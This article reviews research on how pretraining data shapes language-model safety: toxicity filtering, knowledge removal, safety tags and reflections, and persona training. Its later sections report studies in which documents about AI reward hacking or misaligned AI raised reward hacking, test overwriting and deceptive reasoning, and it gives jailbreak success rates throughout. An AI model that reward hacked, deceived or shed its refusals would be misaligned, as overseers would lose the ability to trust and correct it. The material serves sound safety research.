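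Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the data. The training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained each version twice.

To see how the models represented toxicity, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate toxic statements from harmless ones using the activations of each attention head, one of the network's components. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the 25% version than in the version without 4chan, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18. More heads also reached high accuracy, which was more useful because the researchers planned to steer the model through those heads. These results support their theory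 indirectly, since they measured entanglement itself only in the toy network.

They compared several ways of reducing toxicity. Steering shifts the activations of 30 heads as the model writes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, which concern 13 demographic groups, and from RealToxicityPrompts. It also gives the loss on ordinary web text. In each cell, the first figure is for the version without 4chan and the second is for the version with 10%:

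| Method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
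| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the base model more toxic, but every detoxification method left the model trained with 10% 4chan text less toxic than the one trained with none. Steering worked best at 10%. Above that, toxicity after steering rose but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan text.

### How far a small model supports the claim

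Li and colleagues' figures support a narrower conclusion than the definitive answer they claim to give on whether developers should filter toxic text. Strong steering badly damaged the 10% version's general ability, raising its loss to 3.23, so the fairest comparison is between settings with similar losses. Medium steering of the 10% version and strong steering of the clean version both gave a loss of nearly 2.9. At those settings, the 10% version was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues also picked the 10% version because it did best on ToxiGen, which would make its results there look better than they are.

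The benefit also depended on the method. After supervised fine-tuning, the 10% version was only about two points less toxic than the clean one. After DPO, the difference was 11 points on one test and 17 on the other. With strong steering, 38.5% of 200 automatically generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against the 10% version and 46% against the clean one. This 15-prompt difference could be due to chance. Without steering, at least 80% of the prompts succeeded against both.

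C4 is unusually clean, and 4chan is unusually toxic and has its own style, whereas most developers start from web text in which a few per cent of the pages are harmful and have to decide how much of that to remove. The experiment shows that having almost no toxic text can make a small model harder to detoxify, but not that a developer with ordinary web data should add more. The models were also trained on hundreds of times less text than the 15.1 trillion tokens that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used to pre-train its largest K2-Horizon model. Even after filtering, a bigger corpus contains far more toxic text in absolute terms, which might be enough for a model to learn the concept of toxicity. The observation about safety training in the Llama 2 paper is consistent with Li and colleagues' result and comes from much larger models, but it is not a controlled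 experiment.

### Removing knowledge

Other researchers have used filters to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training text. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on the same amount of unfiltered text. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

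The effect is real but modest, and the unfiltered model had not learned much to begin with. The study also shows that a filter is hard to judge in advance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, was the most accurate of the six classifiers in tests on model-written documents. But when the researchers used it as a second check on real web pages, the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than the model trained without filtering. A much smaller classifier, fine-tuned on labelled examples, produced the best results.

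O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, found a larger effect with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out biological knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous information. They searched every page for a list of technical terms, then ran a classifier only on the pages that matched. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every page that matched, about 8% of the pre-training corpus. The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to supply answers without seeing the options, and their unrelated abilities did not measurably suffer.

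O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on related text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by post-training methods. This resistance matters most for open models, because anyone can download and retrain them. But the filtered models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering offers little protection if a model can look up the missing facts.

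Both studies removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They point out that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages. A document filter has to keep such a page, with the unwanted phrase, or lose all of it. Rathi and Radford changed the training loss so that each token has a weight m:

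L = −Σ m × log p(token | preceding tokens)

Each token's weight in the training loss is 0 if a classifier has flagged it and 1 otherwise. A flagged token can still serve as context for the model, but training no longer rewards predicting it. Another version also replaced flagged tokens with a placeholder, which removed them from the model's input.

One study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens harmed biology knowledge less than filtering whole documents. Token filtering also became more effective as models grew. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens left medical ability at the level an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered model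 scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

### Knowledge and disposition

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that removing toxic text can make a model harder to control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between what a model knows and how it tends to behave. Knowledge of a laboratory procedure is precise and appears in only a small number of documents, so a model can't easily reconstruct the procedure if a filter removes them. Being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request doesn't require rare facts. A model can learn how insults work from novels, court reports and arguments about football.

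O'Brien and colleagues offer this as speculation, but other evidence fits it. They tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content in general, and these did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. Users can also get abuse from a filtered model just by writing an abusive sentence, whereas they have to find missing technical knowledge elsewhere before they can put it in a prompt. Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model continued 41% of toxic openings with something toxic.

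Filtering does change a model's dispositions, as the fall in toxic output shows, but the change is easier to reverse. Filtering can also remove some of the knowledge the model needs to recognise abuse. Developers can also rewrite harmful pages instead of deleting them, or filter out text about AI systems that deceive people, as Chen and colleagues propose.

Removing knowledge does not teach a model to refuse. A base model trained without text about weapons may still answer questions about them, but incorrectly. Rathi and Radford tested whether the missing knowledge would interfere with later safety training, and found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

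## Can preferences be built into pre-training itself?

A filter deletes text and leaves the prediction task unchanged. Several research teams have instead kept most of the harmful text, or at least its subject matter, and changed what the model learns from it by labelling it, rewriting it or commenting on it. Models trained this way produce less harmful text and comply with fewer harmful requests. But some of the improvement depends on how developers run the finished model, and the evidence is mixed on how early in training to start using these methods.

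### Labelling each sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways of using preferences during pre-training, including filtering. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate aims: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows a style guide. They used automatic scorers in place of human judges. For toxicity, a classifier gave each sentence a score R, equal to minus the probability that it was toxic.

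| Objective | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Filtering | log p(document) if the document's average R is above t, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional training | log p(tag, segment, tag, segment, …) |
| Unlikelihood | log p(segment) if R is above t, otherwise α Σ log(1 − p(token)) |
| Reward-weighted regression | log p(segment) × exp(R/β) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Σ log p(token) × exp((R − V)/β), plus a term that trains V |

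A segment is a sentence or a line of code, t is a threshold, and V is a running prediction of R. The researchers tuned t, α and β. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in a bad sentence, including ordinary words such as "you". The two regression methods give bad sentences less weight, but the weight is always positive, so the model still learns to imitate them a little.

Conditional training has five steps:

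1. Split each document into segments.
2. Score each segment.
3. Put a "good" tag before every segment that scores at least t, and a "bad" tag before the others.
4. Train on the tagged text with the usual next-token objective.
5. When using the model, start the text with the good tag.

In the mixture formula, a model has to infer from the prompt what kind of writer it is continuing. A tag supplies that information directly. Suppose 5% of sentences are tagged bad, and insults appear in 60% of those and in 0.5% of the sentences tagged good. A model trained on the same text without tags would produce insults in 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 3.5%, of its sentences. A model trained with tags and prompted with the good tag would produce them in 0.5%. These remaining insults are ones the classifier missed, so its accuracy limits how clean the output can be. The model has still learned to write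 abuse, and anyone able to insert the bad tag could make it do so.

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of 4,096 unprompted samples to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pre-training. It also slightly improved accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage, but made the code models worse at solving programming problems. Filtering was the best or second-best method at preventing unwanted text, but for personal information and code style it moved the model's output furthest from GPT-3's. Korbak and colleagues used this distance as a rough measure of lost ability. Unlikelihood training worked well only for toxicity, and the regression methods helped little.

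These scores come from the same classifiers that labelled the training text, so they partly measure how well each model learned the classifiers' biases. Human raters had already found many false positives in the toxicity scores of Welbl and colleagues' filtered models.

Tags can also be easy to override, as with CTRL's Wikipedia token. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each segment worked much better than tagging whole documents. After ten rounds of adversarial testing, their tagged model was still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity rose as testing continued, with no clear sign of levelling off.

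### Preferences during or after pre-training

Korbak and colleagues also tested the usual order, pre-training a model normally and then fine-tuning it on feedback. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and applied the five objectives to the remaining 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens. Conditional training from the start gave better scores than either. It led to 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for the longer fine-tuning and 0.0023 for the shorter.

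Korbak and colleagues used more fine-tuning than is usual, since the instruction-tuning projects they cite devoted between 0.1% and 1.6% of their training budget to that stage. But the comparison doesn't show that early feedback works better than late feedback, because the model that received feedback from the start also received more of it. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. They left out their reinforcement learning experiments because the results could not compete with supervised fine-tuning, so the study provides little evidence about how conditional training would compare with RLHF. Its models were also small, with about 1/1,400 as many parameters as GPT-3.

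### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined several methods to make SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), taking the higher of two classifiers' scores, and handled each page according to its rating.

A language model rewrote the pages rated 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks or history of their content. One page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewritten corpus contains over 100 billion tokens, in styles ranging from podcasts to lectures. Pages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives a reason. The researchers then turned these dialogues into articles about the ethical issues and called the articles moral education.

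They also added a warning tag at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of the text's length. Unlike Korbak and colleagues' tags, it did not mark where a harmful passage began. They mainly used the tag later, in a decoding method called SafeBeam, which chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. SafeBeam tracks several possible continuations at once, discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

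All the models received similar fine-tuning, including examples of refusals, and then complied with few harmful requests. The differences appeared after another round of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which contained nothing harmful but weakened the refusals:

| Pre-training text | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
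| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest pages left the model slightly more vulnerable than training on everything, by five percentage points. This agrees with the 4chan experiment, in which a model that had seen almost no toxic text was harder to detoxify. Adding rewritten pages had a larger effect, lowering the rate by 10.2 points. Refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5 points and moral education by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the biggest gain. Because the researchers added these components one after another, each figure also depends on what the model had already learned.

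### Gains from data and gains from decoding

The complete method in *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lowered the attack success rate by 30.4 points. Changes to the data, tested with ordinary decoding, account for 18.8 of those points. The other 11.6 came from warning tags and SafeBeam together, so the results don't show how much the tags would achieve alone. The paper states that the tags are substantially less effective without SafeBeam.

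Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during fine-tuning, and attacks succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% when they used tags in pre-training. They take this as evidence for early tagging, but the rewritten data probably explains part of the difference, because the 8% matches the result for their complete method, while the model tagged only in fine-tuning had standard pre-training.

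The distinction matters most when a developer releases a model for download. A user can then change the decoding method or switch off an output filter, but the effects of training data remain in the parameters until somebody trains the model further.

General ability hardly changed. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% with unchanged pages and 42.9% with rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. The effect on helpfulness is less clear. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, although they acknowledge a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction. On other requests of this kind, Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2%, about twice as many as their own models of the same size. When they fine-tuned SafeLM's base model on their own conversations, refusals fell to 17.3% but attacks succeeded more often, so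 some of SafeLM's apparent safety came from refusing too much.

### Judging the text just written

Li, Tang and colleagues, who are not the team that added 4chan text to training data, argue that even perfectly safe data can teach a model to do harm. They tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. In this world, a model may say that a drug causes heart failure, since a patient might ask about side effects. It must not name a drug for somebody who wants to cause heart failure. They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens describing this world, fine-tuned them to refuse harmful requests, and measured attack success rates:

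| Treatment of harmful answers in pre-training | Attacks without further training | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, with safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The model had still read which drugs cause harm, even with the harmful answers removed. It had also learned from safe examples to reason backwards from an effect to a drug, and could combine the two. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought the attack rates close to zero, but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model with reflections scored 75.0%.

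Rewriting did worse than removal here, although it had helped in *Safety Pretraining*, probably because a rewritten warning still contains the facts about which drug causes which harm. Rewriting preserves knowledge by design, which is useful for the history of lynching but risky when the knowledge is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that problem by removing text about the underlying biology.

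The reflections in the last row are Li and colleagues' own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split the training text into pieces of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one. Straight after each piece they inserted its label, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category of harm. After an "Unsafe" label they added the end-of-document token, so the model also learned to stop writing. The fine-tuning data used the same format. Unlike Korbak and colleagues' tags, which come before a sentence and influence what the model writes next, these labels come after the text and let the model check what it has written.

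Li and colleagues then applied the method to real web text, using 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens. After deliberately harmful fine-tuning, attacks on their model succeeded 7% of the time, compared with over 75% for both an ordinary model and SafeLM. With SafeBeam, attacks on SafeLM still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

This result assumes that the developer controls both fine-tuning and use, as a company does when customers can reach its model only through a paid service. The developer mixed a few examples, such as 30, from each model's earlier supervised fine-tuning into the new fine-tuning data. For the reflection model only, it also made each answer begin with a reflection. Without these two measures, the attack rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. The method therefore offers little protection for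 a model that anyone can download and retrain.

To find out what pre-training contributed, Li and colleagues compared this model with one that learned the reflections only after pre-training. The model with early reflections recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, against 80.4% for the other, but raised slightly more false alarms. It also kept the habit of reflecting for longer during harmful fine-tuning. However, as in Korbak and colleagues' study, the model trained early had seen far more examples than the other. Across models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, those with late reflections improved rapidly with size at recognising unsafe text, but did not catch up with those with early reflections.

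### Adding a first-person voice

Minder and colleagues tried to teach a model more than the difference between safe and unsafe text. Their method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, gives the model many examples of the character they want the assistant to have. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm, relationships and power. They then gave a language model the first part of a web page, and it wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing relevant articles of the constitution.

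The researchers inserted each reflection at a random point in its page, preceded by a special token that would later introduce the assistant's replies in chats. They trained the model to predict both the page and the reflection, but hid the reflection when the model predicted the rest of the page, so that those predictions did not depend on it.

About 10% of documents received a reflection. Half of the annotated text came from pages that SafeLM's classifier had rated 3 or higher for harm, and the other half came from a random sample of harmless pages. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. The classifier raised many false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reassessed 975 pages with the highest harm rating, it confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as harmless or nearly so. The estimate that 5.5% of documents in this corpus were harmful is therefore probably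 too high, although the check did not test for harmful pages that the classifier had missed.

The main experiment used 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. It compared ordinary pre-training, training without the harmful pages, and three versions with reflections added throughout pre-training, only in midtraining, or in both. All five then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations. The same generator had written the answers in the persona's voice, and 10% of the prompts concerned safety.

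The early and late versions were trained on the same reflections, so this comparison tests the effect of timing better than those by Korbak and colleagues or Li and colleagues. The results for values differed from those for jailbreaks.

On dilemmas involving AI risks such as deception and seeking power, early insertion lowered the rate of misaligned choices by about 19 percentage points compared with late insertion and about 18 points compared with ordinary pre-training, so late insertion brought no improvement. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the reductions were only about 4 and 2 points. On the hardest questions about the constitution, the advantage of early over late insertion grew from about 7 to 14 points.

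Adding the reflections late was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks. All three versions with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the two without, and the late version did at least as well as the early one at both scales. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections may strengthen the refusals learned in fine-tuning.

In the smaller experiment, third-person reflections and plain summaries each left the model's constitution score close to that of ordinary pre-training. Limiting the reflections to only harmful pages or only harmless ones also weakened the results. These findings fit the idea that the model learns a persona from a consistent speaker, not just facts about ethics.

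### Connecting the persona to the assistant

A persona learned in pre-training is of little use if the assistant does not adopt it. Minder and colleagues call the link between the persona and the assistant persona binding. When they fine-tuned on the same prompts but with the original answers instead of answers in the persona's voice, the benefit on AI-risk dilemmas largely disappeared. Using the same special token in pre-training and fine-tuning made little difference.

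They also removed all fine-tuning examples that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles, at an average of 21% of its usual rate, whereas the ordinary model never did. Some of what the assistant expressed must therefore have come from pre-training. Increasing the share of safety prompts in fine-tuning from 0% to 60% had little effect on the value scores but improved resistance to jailbreaks, with most of the gain coming from the first 5%.

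Refusals were easier to remove than values. When the researchers edited the finished models to suppress refusals, or replaced the chat format, every version became vulnerable and the models with reflections lost the most protection, but the early versions still had the best value scores. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate for direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Early reflections gave no clear protection against this increase. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry training brought the rate back to about 2%.

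### The case for starting early

The growth from 4 to 19 points is the best evidence here for shaping values early, but it comes from only two scales, which differed in model size and amount of text. The versions also differed in more than timing. The late version received its reflections in a concentrated final stage, while the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, was falling to zero. At the larger scale, that stage took nearly three times as many steps as the one it replaced, mainly because the documents were packed inefficiently.

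The dilemmas are also an indirect measure. Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to two actions, because small models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. They found that only 42.8% of the benchmark's original risk labels were clearly correct, and they used only the dilemmas with those labels. The models ranked the same on the original set. Even with correct labels, the dilemmas cannot show whether a model would act on its choices when it has tools and a real task.

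Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested timing with the methods from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before that point, the models saw only safe text. The best starting point depended on the test and the decoding method:

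| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised adversarial prompts | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies on the model associating the warning tag with harmful text. An early start gives the model longer to learn that association, which could explain why SafeBeam usually worked better with one. Simple classifiers also separated safe from harmful text more easily using the internal activations of models that had started early. For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may benefit from learning language and general facts first.

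Models that started earlier also saw more rewritten text and refusals, so this experiment did not hold the amount of safety data constant. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. Their delayed models also began with safe text, unlike a normal base model, which is trained on harmful web text from the beginning. The results support training on safe text before introducing the rewritten material, but they don't show that a developer can train on ordinary web text first and add safety data later with the same effect.

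Sam and colleagues disagree with Minder and colleagues less than it first appears. Sam and colleagues measured harmful completions and compliance with harmful requests, and Minder and colleagues also found that an early start was unnecessary for resisting jailbreaks. Of the two, only Minder and colleagues measured choices between competing values, where early insertion made a large difference. Tice and colleagues measured something closer to those choices, using scenarios about AI behaviour, yet found that late insertion gave most of the benefit. It is therefore still uncertain whether values need to be present from the start. The answer affects methods such as Model Spec Midtraining, which teaches a model its intended values only after most of pre-training is over.

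## Do opinions in the text, including those about AI, carry over to the model?

Web text is full of opinions that no filter for harmful content would catch, on subjects from taxes to eating meat. It also contains many predictions about how AI systems will behave. Experiments show that a model trained further on text with a consistent viewpoint tends to move towards that viewpoint, though often only slightly. Text about AI can have a much larger effect on how a model answers questions about what an AI should do. Researchers disagree about how much these effects matter once the model has been trained to be an assistant.

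### Partisan news and forums

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, took two language models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained them further on partisan text. They built six corpora of similar size from left-wing, centrist and right-wing text on news sites and Reddit. They wanted to study ordinary partisanship, so they first removed anything that a classifier rated as hateful.

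Feng and colleagues measured the effect with the political compass test, a questionnaire with 62 statements. It gives a social score (liberal to conservative) and an economic score (left to right), each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa predicts missing words, so they had it fill in the blank in "I … with this statement" and compared the total probabilities of words like "agree" and words like "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model classified whether the reply agreed.

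Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward the politics of that text. After training on left-wing Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, which is mildly conservative, to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. More partisan text and longer training did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

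Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. On one dataset, their overall accuracy was almost the same, between 88.3% and 88.8%, but they made different mistakes. The two left-wing versions scored about 90% on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.8% and 88.0% for the right-wing versions. The right-wing versions were slightly better at detecting it against white people. In a separate test on misinformation, models were stricter with outlets from the opposing political side. Training text that contains no overt hate could therefore cause a moderation tool to protect some groups less well than others.

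These results are more persuasive than the compass scores. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the test concentrates on Western debates and that critics find its statements vague and its scoring unclear. Its two scores also can't show when a model leans left on one social issue and right on another. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the study is better evidence that political views can carry over than of how far they would shift a recent model.

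### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to add a single value, compassion for animals. They chose it partly because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of new text easier to see. They generated about 2,500 documents, many in the style of institutional reports, in which concern for animals leads to better results. The documents never told the reader to care about animals, but they did claim that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for non-human beings.

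For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is already an assistant. The researchers then trained both on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals. They tested the models with ANIMA, their own set of 26 questions on subjects such as farming and city planning, and a language model marked the answers:

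| Unrelated examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' initial 36-point advantage almost disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples, partly because the second model improved. ANIMA therefore seems to measure skill at answering questions as well as compassion. Ordinary instruction data also raised a base model's score from about 10% to between 17% and 20%.

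The initial advantage doesn't show that documents are a better format for teaching values. The first model learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from 0.19 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also wrote the documents and marked the answers, so it may have favoured a style like its own. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh had two other models write the documents from the same templates, the scores were eight or nine points lower.

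Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for people than models trained on documents about urban density. That difference persisted after instruction-tuning, although the test had only 15 questions. Documents that linked compassion to AI assistants also made a base model more compassionate towards animals than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. This fits the idea of personas from *The Persona Selection Model*, because a claim about AI assistants is evidence of how the assistant is likely to behave, while general advocacy is evidence of how some writers think.

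### Self-fulfilling misalignment

If descriptions of kind AI systems can make a model kinder, descriptions of treacherous ones might make it worse. Turner (2025) called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. A base model is trained on science fiction about murderous computers, technical papers about deceptive AI and blog posts predicting that powerful AI will have bad goals. When a prompt then describes the model as an AI, it may predict that an AI would behave badly and behave that way itself.

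Changing a model's behaviour through text about AI requires more than the imitation in the partisan experiments. A left-wing Reddit post expresses left-wing views, and a model can learn to write similar posts. An essay warning that AI systems will lie is usually honest itself, so to become less honest from reading it, a model has to apply a claim about AI systems in general to its own behaviour. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the relevant fact appears in the training text and not in the prompt.

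Some readers objected that a capable AI would work out how to deceive people even if nobody had written about it. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the concern is that training on text that says "AI deceives" might make a model more inclined to deceive, whether or not it would eventually have discovered deception by itself. Turner proposed measuring the effect before trying remedies on a large scale, and described the hypothesis as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

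### Documents about reward hacking

There was already some experimental evidence from preliminary tests at Anthropic, which Hu, Wright and colleagues reported in January 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by tampering with the code that checks an answer. The researchers had a model write two sets of documents, one describing a world in which Claude always reward hacks and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking but gave no examples for a model to copy.

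They then continued training several base models on one set or the other. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% of responses to 9.1% after the "always" documents and fell to 3.5% after the "never" documents. In a base version of Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%. But one large model showed no increase after the "always" documents, and the smallest showed no decrease after the "never" documents.

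The models' written reasoning changed more. The largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 0.5% of responses before this training, and in 7.3% after training on the "always" documents. Attempts to overwrite the tests for their code, the most blatant form of cheating, remained very rare. After a light round of training on answer formats, the Haiku model trained on the "always" documents tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary version.

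Hu and colleagues next applied more realistic post-training, either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Test overwriting fell to about zero, and the increase in deception disappeared except in one version of the reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning was still slightly more common (1.5% against 0.1%). Small differences in ordinary reward hacking and in flattery of the user's political views remained after some of the methods. The effects generally persisted more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest this is because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on responses from another source.

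A further experiment suggests that post-training may hide a tendency without removing it. After supervised fine-tuning, the models rarely reasoned about reward. When the researchers then trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating, all of them cheated more, but those previously trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

Hu and colleagues used a lot of text, 92 million tokens in one set and 150 million in the other, and put all of it at the end of pre-training. The documents also named Claude and repeated the same few claims. Stories about AI on the web are more varied and much sparser. The experiment therefore shows that out-of-context reasoning can change behaviour, but not that ordinary web text has this effect.

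### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues came closer to testing ordinary pre-training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and changed only the text about AI. They compared four versions:

- The unfiltered model read the web text as it was.
- The filtered model read text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI.
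- The third model read unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that choose misaligned actions.
- The fourth read unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that choose aligned actions.

The blocklist removed any page that contained terms such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also removed pages that mentioned both an intelligent machine and a negative word such as "kills" or "manipulates". The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and the list flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data. They replaced these pages with repeats of the remaining ones to keep the amount of text constant.

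The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text in the third and fourth models. They included news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. The researchers wrote them to match 2,671 of their test scenarios, which a language model had created from articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each scenario had thousands of matching documents, in which an AI faces a similar situation, makes its choice and explains why it rejected the alternative. Another 1,503 scenarios, created from a textbook, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

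| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% |

Removing the discussion of AI helped, but adding documents about aligned AI helped much more. These documents worked almost as well when added to unfiltered text as to filtered text, where the rate was 4.2%. This is convenient for developers because the blocklist also removed harmless material, such as a news report about a robot that finds land mines. A model trained without any text about AI would also be worse at answering questions about the subject, which many users ask about.

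The misaligned-AI documents had a weaker effect than these figures suggest. Random guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model's choices became closer to random. The rate did not rise on the held-out scenarios.

### After fine-tuning and preference training

Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation on more than 250,000 pairs of responses. They also trained versions that received the synthetic documents late, either only in midtraining or in an extra stage of one billion tokens after it. Both late versions read about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth as much as the models that read it throughout. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the scenarios with matching documents, with no system prompt after post-training:

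| Documents added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| None, AI text removed | – | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% |
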